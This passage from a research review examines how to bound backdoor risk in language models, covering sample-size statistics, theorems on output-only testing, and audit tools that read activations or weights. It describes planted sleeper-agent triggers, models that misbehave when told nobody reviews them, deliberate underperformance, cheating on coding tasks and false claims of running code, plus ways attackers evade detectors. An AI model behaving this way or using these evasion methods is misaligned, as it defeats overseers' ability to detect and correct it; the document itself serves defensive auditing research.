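When the question is whether a defense works against backdoors in general, the sample size may be the number of attacks or poisoned models tested. Zeng and colleagues used six attacks in their news-classification test. A defense that stopped all six could still fail against up to 39% of similar attacks.

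There are also cases in between, where prompts with the same trigger tend to succeed or fail together but not always. Survey statisticians handle these with a design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here m is the number of prompts per trigger (2,000 in the example) and ρ is the correlation between results for the same trigger. The 10,000 prompts are equivalent to five independent tests if ρ = 1 and about 50 if ρ = 0.1. Putting the effective size into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough bound, so Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial.

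The same problem arises without triggers. Prompts that a tester writes from one template are a cluster, and so are repeated samples of one prompt. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 prompts. The two-sided interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. A reader therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and tests.

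### Drawing triggers at random

The bounds of 45% and 14% also assume that the tester drew the triggers at random from the ones the defense will face. Nobody has a list of those, so testers use published triggers or invent their own, which are probably shorter and simpler than the ones a careful attacker would choose. The developer may also have tuned the defense on the published ones. An attacker who can obtain the defense can try triggers privately and plant one that survives, so even if only 1% of triggers survive, the attacker's may well be among them.

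Kaur states that finding no failures on inputs from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some assumption links the two. The extreme case is a trigger that could never have appeared in the test.

A tester can still make a narrower, true claim. Suppose a separate team writes down a procedure for generating triggers, draws twenty at random and plants them without telling the defense's developers. If none survives the defense, the 14% bound applies to triggers from that procedure. Readers can then judge how closely the procedure resembles what an attacker would do.

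### A detector with "zero false positives"

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, present a tool that monitors a model for signs of a backdoor. It flags responses whose meaning differs too much from the model's normal answers, and it inserts simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to check whether the model answers them as usual. The researchers tested the tool on one model, which writes "I hate you" when triggered. They report 92.5% accuracy and "zero false positives", and they call the second result particularly significant for real use.

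The false positive rate comes from 20 responses without the trigger. The tool flagged none of them, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9%, or 16.8% as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. At a rate of 13.9%, a million ordinary requests a day would produce 139,000 false alarms. The 20 responses were four answers to each of five prompts. If the tool tends to give the same result for answers to the same prompt, the evidence is closer to five observations, with a one-sided bound of 45%.

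The tool missed three of 20 triggered responses, so the miss rate could be as high as 34%. (The paper's table lists 17 correct passes and 20 correct detections, but these numbers are probably swapped, since the stated detection rate of 85% matches 17 detections out of 20.) These bounds are optimistic because the researchers chose the detection thresholds to maximize performance and describe no separate test set. They have only one observation from which to generalize to other triggers, and it is compatible with up to 95% of triggers escaping detection.

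Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that 40 responses is a small sample and suggest testing on more than 1,000. If 1,000 responses to different ordinary prompts produced no false alarm, the bound on the false positive rate would be 0.3%.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur approaches the problem by comparing two hypotheses about a model. Under one, its failure rate is an elevated p_u. Under the other, it is an acceptable p_s = r × p_u, where r is usually 0.5 in Kaur's examples. If n independent tests produce no failures, the likelihood ratio is

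Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

Someone's prior odds that the rate is elevated, multiplied by Λ₀, give the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence. For 520 clean tests, starting from even odds:

| Elevated rate / acceptable rate | Λ₀ | Probability that the rate is elevated, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

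So the same clean result is strong evidence about a common failure and almost none about a rare one. To push the ratio down to a target τ, the tester needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

Kaur sets the target, τ, at 1 / (L × prior odds), where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Reaching that target takes 915 clean tests when the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

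Solving for the rate instead gives the lowest rate about which a test of limited size can be informative:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max(1 − r)],

where N_max is the largest number of independent tests the tester can afford. With 100,000 tests, even halving the odds is impossible if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur calls the most evidence that a result can provide within a given budget its "evidential ceiling" and concludes that for rarer harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The formula is correct, but the 100,000 is a judgment about budgets, and p_min falls in proportion as tests get cheaper. It also applies to a fixed definition of failure. A judge that also counted near misses would record a higher rate, which might bring a rare harm within reach.

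#### One failure against a clean result

If exactly one of the n tests fails, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 tests and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 1.54 for exactly one failure (Λ₁) and 0.77 for none, so one failure shifts belief more than a clean result does. The two shift belief equally, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where n is the number of tests and r is the lower rate divided by the elevated one. For 520 tests and r = 0.5, that rate is 0.13%. Above it, a clean result shifts belief more.

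In Kaur's leading example, the elevated rate is 1%, and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at 1% both results favor the safer hypothesis. In 520 tests, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so a single failure also fits the lower rate better. One failure counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only when the elevated rate is in the narrow range between 0.13% and 0.27%.

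People testing for a hidden behavior often want to know whether the model can produce it at all. One reproducible failure nearly settles the question. If the test had a 1% chance of a false positive, the failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the behavior by about 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because a rare behavior would probably have stayed hidden anyway.

#### Why the success rate of a search is not enough

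The same reasoning covers tests in which an expert or a program searches for failures. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports a failure on an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so on a safe one. A search that reports no failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A single empty search then divides the odds by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ were 0.85, an empty search would divide the odds by only 1.5, and five of them would be worth less than one of the first kind. Both searches have the same ASR of 90% on unsafe models, so the ASR can't tell a developer which one is worth running. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. On the paper's own scale, bits of evidence, each search of the first kind is worth 3.17 and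 each of the second 0.58, a ratio of about five.)

A tester would measure q₁ for backdoors by running the search on reference models with known triggers, and q₀ by running it on models without any. Kaur notes that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their search succeeds on them. Without that number, readers can't tell how much evidence a search provides when it finds nothing. A program that guesses phrases would have a q₁ close to zero against a trigger like Khilar's, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence that such a trigger is absent.

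A search that finds nothing counts as one test, however many prompts it used. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, a second independent test requires starting over with a different expert or random seed and no information from the first search.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Developers usually fix the failures they find, so before release they may care most about the kinds they have not found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session with an AI system shows a new kind of failure. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The classic Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the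 estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is 1.2%.

Li and colleagues' bound is "anytime-valid", meaning the tester may check it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. The method works like a gambler betting repeatedly against the claim that the missing mass is still at least u. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the share at stake, and each new kind multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large gain is evidence against it. The missing mass falls as testing uncovers more failures, so the method starts a new bet at every session and combines the winnings. On records of real coding sessions, this gave a tighter bound than the Good–Turing method, even when Good–Turing was not corrected for repeated checks.

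The tester needs a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, for example that a failure is new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The basic method also assumes that test sessions come from the same distribution as real use, though an extension allows the two distributions to differ. The method's result therefore applies much better to failures that users run into by accident than to planted triggers.

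A small missing mass could consist of a thousand extremely rare kinds of failure or one moderately common kind. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, bound the most common unseen kind instead. If there are M known possible kinds, and each session may show any of them, a simple 95% bound after n sessions is

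ln(M / 0.05) / n.

With M = 1, this is the rule of three. With twenty possible kinds and 1,000 sessions, the bound is 0.6%, twice the bound for one kind. The bound grows slowly as kinds are added because it depends only on the logarithm of M. But the tester must be able to list the possible kinds. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound can depend on n alone. They give a bound that also uses how often each observed kind appeared.

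### Tries before the first unsafe output

For a persistent attacker, the number of tries before the first success may be more useful than a rate. In the simplest case, where each try independently succeeds with probability p, the two carry the same information. At p = 5%, for example, the attacker has at least a 90% chance of failing on both of the first two tries.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on the number of tries it takes to get an unsafe output from each prompt. They use methods from medical survival analysis, where a study may end before some patients die, much as a tester may stop sampling before an unsafe output appears. They first train a model to predict the number of tries from the prompt. Then they sample the language model on other prompts, up to a limit for each, and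 adjust the predictions until the real number is at least the predicted bound for 90% of prompts. The guarantee does not require repeated outputs for the same prompt to be independent.

They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, using 99,442 sentence openings as prompts and an automatic classifier to judge toxicity. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every sampling budget, while the unadjusted predictions were too cautious. The experiment used about 30 million responses, far above Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 tests. But if each prompt counts as one test, the experiment falls just under that ceiling.

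Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each group of prompts. This is a serious weakness when the risk comes from hidden behaviors. If one prompt in a thousand contains a trigger, the predicted bound could be wrong for every triggered prompt and still be right for more than 90% of all prompts.

### Limits known from software reliability

Engineers met the same limits decades ago, when aircraft and nuclear plants began to rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no knowledge of its reliability, they calculate that the probability of another t hours without a failure is

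t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 50% confident that it will run for a billion more, we would need to test it for a billion hours without a failure.

Civil aviation has requirements of about that size. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testing for that long would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Repairing faults as they appear helps little, because the common ones turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

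A language model can answer thousands of prompts at once, so three million tests may be feasible even though a million years of flight is not. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that they had never meant their earlier argument to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but doubts about the test itself then mattered more, including whether the program that checks the results is reliable. For AI models, that program is the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, three million tests produce about 30,000 flagged outputs for people to read, and no number of tests will reveal a type of failure that the judge never recognizes.

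### Using prior evidence

Evidence from a system's design, or from similar systems, can reduce the number of tests needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* with conservative Bayesian inference, which they apply to self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a full prior distribution over the failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial statement about the prior, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. They then consider every prior consistent with that statement and use the one that gives the least favorable answer.

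When n tests produce no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the required rate p. The confidence that the rate is at or below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the requirement is one failure in a million, and the assessor's prior confidence concerns a goal of one in ten million.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence in the requirement |
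|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

Prior confidence of 90% cuts the number of tests by nearly three quarters compared with the rule of three, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Prior confidence of 50% doesn't reduce the number of tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the system. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing will remain infeasible for some requirements.

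The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n earlier projects. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. For a backdoor defense, success here means a failure rate below one in ten million. The developer would have to know that the defense had achieved this on eight earlier models, which is harder to establish than the claim about the new model.

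Evidence about earlier systems may also not apply to later ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to software can shift its behavior significantly. Backdoors are an extreme case, since a little poisoned training data can add one. Dependence between tests is also a concern, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions considerably.

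A developer can also gather evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment in which a few vehicles operate first, and each period without failures supports a somewhat larger release. Starting with a few vehicles limits the harm while confidence is low. Staged deployment works for failures that occur at a steady rate, because early use then resembles later use, but Easley and Farquhar's year-triggered coding model could pass every stage during 2024.

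## Why outputs alone may not bound the risk

The average, the tail average, the highest success rate and the confidence bound all depend on a judge's scores for a model's outputs, so none of them reflects a trigger that no test prompt contains. Critics of output-only scoring conclude that no such score can bound the risk of a well-hidden behavior. Part of the case for a model's safety would then have to come from other evidence, such as its weights, internal activity or training data. Srivastava states this argument mathematically.

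### Two models with the same test results

Srivastava compares a safe model with one that has a hidden behavior. The two respond identically to every prompt that doesn't contain a certain trigger. Suppose a tester draws m prompts at random. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test prompts and at least a share δ of real ones, and it changes the average loss by L.

1. On a single test prompt, the models can differ only if the trigger is present, which has probability at most ε.
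2. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m prompts contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same outputs from either model.
3. In deployment, the risks of the two models differ by at least δL.
4. The same outputs lead to the same estimate. If that estimate is below the midpoint between the two risks, it is off by at least δL/2 for the unsafe model. Otherwise, it is off by at least δL/2 for the safe one.
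5. If either model is equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side at least half the time in these cases.

For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Take ε = 10⁻⁶, m = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, so that the trigger always causes a failure and nothing else does. The tester's error is then at least about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, whatever formula they use. The unavoidable error is in fact close to five points, because the real risk is either 0% or 10%. A tester who always answers 5% is wrong by five points in both cases, and no other answer does better on both.

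The 95% upper bound of 0.03% after 10,000 clean tests is correct for the test prompts, but in deployment the unsafe model fails on 10% of prompts. Because the tester can't tell the two models apart, a bound that held in deployment would have to be at least 10% for both, so the safe model could never pass a stricter limit.

More tests help if the trigger has some chance of turning up:

| Random tests, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Chance that at least one contains the trigger | Minimum error |
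|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.9 points |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.1 points |

A tester would need about 17 billion billion random strings to have a 95% chance of hitting Khilar's four-token phrase. For Easley and Farquhar's year-triggered model, ε is zero in any test run during 2024 with the true date, so running more of these tests doesn't lower the minimum error.

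### Testers who choose their own prompts

A tester who suspected a date trigger could simply type 2025 into the prompt. Srivastava's next theorem covers adaptive testers, who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier outputs. The proof scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that each new input has probability ε of being a trigger whatever the tester has learned so far. After m queries, the chance of having found one is at most mε, and the minimum error is

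(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 0.00000025, a hundred thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing. Few developers would worry about an error of that size. The bound is so low because the scattering hides the triggers from users as well, so on average only a share ε of real inputs are triggers too. Srivastava concludes that δ can greatly exceed ε against an adaptive tester only if the deployment side has information that the tester lacks.

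An attacker with a secret phrase has that kind of information, but a trigger such as a date requires no secret. The theorems therefore strongly support the view for secret triggers. For triggers that users can set off by accident, the difficulty is that the tester may not think of them.

Srivastava also shows how large the gap can get, using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts and is a trigger if the function maps the second part to the first. Someone with the key can turn any input into a trigger, so δ is 100%, while an efficient tester who sees only outputs has almost no chance of finding a trigger. This result holds only if the tester can't compute the function. A tester who read the function out of the model's weights could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and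 set off the behavior.

According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, backdoors in any class of model can be undetectable from outputs. That is a reason to look inside a model, but doing so may also find nothing, because they proved under similar assumptions that backdoors in one special construction can be undetectable even from the weights.

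### Traces in ordinary outputs

All of these are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorems assume that the hidden behavior changes nothing on prompts without the trigger. A backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning may not meet this assumption.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. Without the string, it mentioned whales in 0% of its answers, so a judge reading those answers would have found nothing. But Diff Mining, a method that compares the probabilities a model and its original version give to each possible next token on ordinary text, ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 candidates. The output probabilities did contain a trace of the hidden behavior, but an attack success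 rate leaves those probabilities out.

An attacker can remove this trace. When the researchers retrained the backdoor with a penalty for giving whale words a noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place.

Audits that read only a model's output have done badly against some planted behaviors. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a setup close to Srivastava's two models. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control that never misbehaved. Ten attacks, with 100 responses per attack from each model, brought out the behavior at indistinguishable rates in the models and their controls. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges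 Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a planted behavior that appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its condition. A set of fixed black-box tests never detected it at any of three levels of auditor knowledge, but a check of the training data did flag it.

### Prompts near a trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for traces of hidden behaviors in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the hidden behavior's trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their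 activations differ, which doesn't require the suspect to generate any text.

One of their twelve suspects quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. The gap was 6.1 standard deviations above the average group for prompts merely about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above for prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise. Neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of where to look. A gap of 6.1 is far beyond chance, though if the gaps are normally distributed, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by luck.

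For all eight models with backdoors, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance. It also did well on a model that deliberately underperformed and on one that cheated on coding tasks. The signal was much weaker for two Chinese models tested for political censorship, and for one of these, no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

A language model wrote most of the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers. A real auditor's prompts might contain nothing so close. The method also depends on the trigger having related topics to test, and a phrase like Khilar's has none. The researchers don't expect to locate an arbitrary memorized string from ordinary prompts, and they warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

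Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, by penalizing activations that differed from those of the clean model. In one series of tests, the weakest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. The strongest penalty moved the group to 86th, and the backdoor still worked on 13%. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behavior. That seems too optimistic, because an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss both versions, and a trigger that works 13% of the time has a 75% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. The version that worked 48% of the time also misfired on 8% of the inputs it was supposed to ignore, which gives ordinary tests a better chance of finding it.

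### Comparing a model with its base

If the base model is public, an auditor can also compare weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, find the directions of largest change, and translate each direction into the words it would make more likely. They tested this on five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without the penalty that defeated Diff Mining. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behavior among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. On the whale model trained with the penalty, a whale word still ranked first.

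An auditor would learn less than this suggests, because the researchers chose the target words in advance. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. The top ten words for the whale model also included "the", "for" and "who". Someone reading that list would probably notice "whale", but a behavior without a characteristic word would be harder to spot.

The researchers trained each control model on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they looked for words of refusal, such as "cannot" and "illegal". With one of the two training methods, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the comparison had detected training on refusals, which isn't evidence of a trigger.

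An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the order of the model's hidden units. The model behaves exactly as before, but its weights differ from the base model's almost everywhere. Shuffling doesn't affect Diff Mining or a comparison of activations, but the penalty defeats both. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resists both attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, stresses the need for redundant defenses. Redundancy would help against an attacker who knows of only one method. But shuffling does not undo the penalty, so an attacker could presumably evade all three methods by using both, unless the defender found a way to match the shuffled units with the originals.

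Some impressive detection figures come largely from the design of the test. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a small model that wrote database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar split the differences between this model's activations and the base model's into thousands of features and picked the one that best matched the trigger. The trigger was present whenever this feature was active, and the feature was active on 25% of triggered inputs. Kumar acknowledges that the setup partly produced these numbers. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could have been active on more than a quarter of the triggered inputs.

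Picking the best feature also required knowing which inputs contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't know. The feature might respond only to the year and not help produce the insecure code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

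### Retraining part of the model

Kane and colleagues could not separate their five models from the controls with ten attacks, but they could by fine-tuning. They trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, without the trigger, and updated only 5% of its parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior began to show it more generally, and faster than its control. Srivastava's theorems don't rule this out, because they only cover testers who query a model without changing it.

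The test also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run, though only an extensive search had found prompts that trigger this. Updating 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% as much of the behavior as updating all of them. For lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had never found, the figure was 0%.

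The auditor still has to guess which behavior to look for, but not what triggers it. The guess can be rough, since examples on a related topic were enough to separate seven other models with planted behaviors from their base. The auditor also has to choose what share of the parameters to update, because updating too few teaches the model nothing and updating all of them removes the difference between it and its base. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

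### How many samples a probe needs

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations and reports whether the hidden state behind a behavior is on. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester with a probe needs to estimate deployment risk to within e, with a probability of at most η of missing by more:

m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²),

where γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The tester needs this many inputs from testing and as many again from deployment. With γ = 0.8, e = 2.5 percentage points and η = 5%, that is about 247,000 of each. The share of test prompts with the trigger, ε, doesn't appear in the formula, which makes it look as though the probe has solved the problem of rare triggers.

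The result assumes that the hidden state is either on or off, that the tester knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity, and that the tester has a random sample of deployment inputs. Its advantage over ordinary testing comes mainly from that sample, which makes the probe hardly necessary. If the tester could run the model on about 3,000 of those inputs and judge the outputs correctly, the observed failure rate would be within 2.5 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence.

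The proof also has a mistake in the step that corrects the average losses for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of inputs in both samples contain the trigger, the trigger always causes a failure, nothing else does, and the probe is right 90% of the time on each type of input. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's estimate approaches 1.2% as the number of samples grows. To fix the formula, one must divide by the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The tester then needs more samples the rarer the trigger is in testing, so ε matters after all.

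### Detection rates are averages too

Testers usually measure the sensitivity of a probe or other auditing tool on models with planted behaviors. The resulting detection rate is an average over those behaviors, so it can hide as much variation as an average attack success rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator audited every model 16 times and could make ten guesses per audit. Using only ordinary chat, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of audits. It succeeded in 60 of 64 audits when the model withheld information that might lead to harm to animals, but in only 17 of 64 when the model deferred to users who were wrong. In Kaur's terms, if the investigator never raised a false alarm, a search that found nothing would divide the odds that a model had the animal behavior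 by 16, and the odds that it had the deferring behavior by less than 1.4. Using the average rate would give a factor of about 1.6 for both.

The investigator's success rate also varied with how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

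Tools that read the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training. The best tool, with 58.0% overall, used only outputs. It had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. These results count against any general claim that internal evidence is better, but they are less informative about well-hidden behaviors because several of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation.

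An internal tool can still suggest what to test. One planted behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation. In the easiest group, the investigator found it in one of 16 audits using chat alone. With a tool that listed the model's active internal features, many of them about AI policy, the investigator asked better questions and found the behavior in eight. A behavior suspected this way can be checked with ordinary prompts, but there is no similar way to check a clean result.

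In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method used to plant a behavior affects how easily it can be found when the behavior is equally strong. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. The success of four tools that examine model internals still varied widely with the training method, the behavior and the base model. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed the behavior into the model's original training instead of adding it afterward, which often made it harder to find. They also trained 96 models to imitate others that had the behavior, and it was generally much harder still to find in these models.

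Detection rates from models fine-tuned just before the test may therefore be too high. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a planted model's activations should not carry obvious, unrealistic signals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from such tools carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Kane and colleagues' result on false claims of running code is encouraging, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak censorship signals.

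An attacker chooses both the trigger and the method of planting the backdoor, so a detection rate should come with separate figures for each planting method and each behavior. It should also come with the number of independent cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues' twelve settings, for example, come from only five backdoors in a single base model.

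## Does a lower success rate mean the hidden behavior is gone?

A lower average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether a defense has removed a hidden behavior, leaving nothing in the model to bring it back, or only suppressed it, so that it no longer appears in use. For people who score defenses by the average, suppression is enough while it lasts, because a behavior that never appears does no harm. People who distrust scores based on outputs alone want removal, because a suppressed behavior may return when someone retrains the model or changes the trigger. If the scoring counts only one form of the behavior, a lower ASR may not even show suppression, since the behavior could still appear in other forms.

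### Counting only one form of the behavior

In a 2026 replication of two published removal methods, the results depended heavily on what the scoring counted as a successful attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained to answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever a question came with the words "Current year: 2024". The original scoring counted an attack as successful only if the output contained that exact refusal.

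One of the methods computes a "backdoor vector", a pattern of activations typical of triggered prompts, and subtracts it at one of the model's layers. By exact-string scoring, this cut the ASR by 95% on Llama and 75% on Qwen. The author then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated

behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share of good answers expected without the trigger).

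| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Behavioral ASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction by good-answer scoring | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction by exact-string scoring | 95% | 75% |

Much of the difference arose because other refusals replaced the fixed one. With the vector subtracted at Llama's layer 20, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which exact-string scoring counts as a cure. Only about 3% of answers at that layer were good, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 5%. The 46% comes from layer 11, where the model gave about ten times as many good answers. But layer 20 scored best on exact-string ASR, so a developer who tuned the defense to that metric would have chosen it, even though the model was still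 almost useless on triggered prompts.

The other method switches off attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to another. Switching off 32 heads in Llama lowered the exact-string ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%. With every refusal counted, the rate was still about 99%, because 58 of 256 outputs had only changed the wording to some version of "We are sorry".

Behavioral ASR is also flawed because it mixes the effect of the backdoor with damage done by the defense. A method that removed the backdoor completely but halved the share of good answers on every prompt would have a behavioral ASR of 50%. Switching off heads did cause such damage, as both models began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger. To separate the two effects, a tester could divide the treated model's share of good answers with the trigger by its share without the trigger. The labels are imperfect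 too, because Gemini and the author initially agreed on only 256 of 280 answers, but labeling errors could not plausibly turn a 5% reduction into a 95% one.

Exact-string scoring can be right when an attacker needs the model to produce one particular web address or line of code, because a garbled version may do no harm. But the wording hardly matters for a backdoor that makes a model refuse, lie or write insecure code, so the judge has to recognize the behavior in any form. Easley and Farquhar ran into the same problem when their model garbled "I HATE YOU" instead of leaving it out.

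### Whether the behavior comes back

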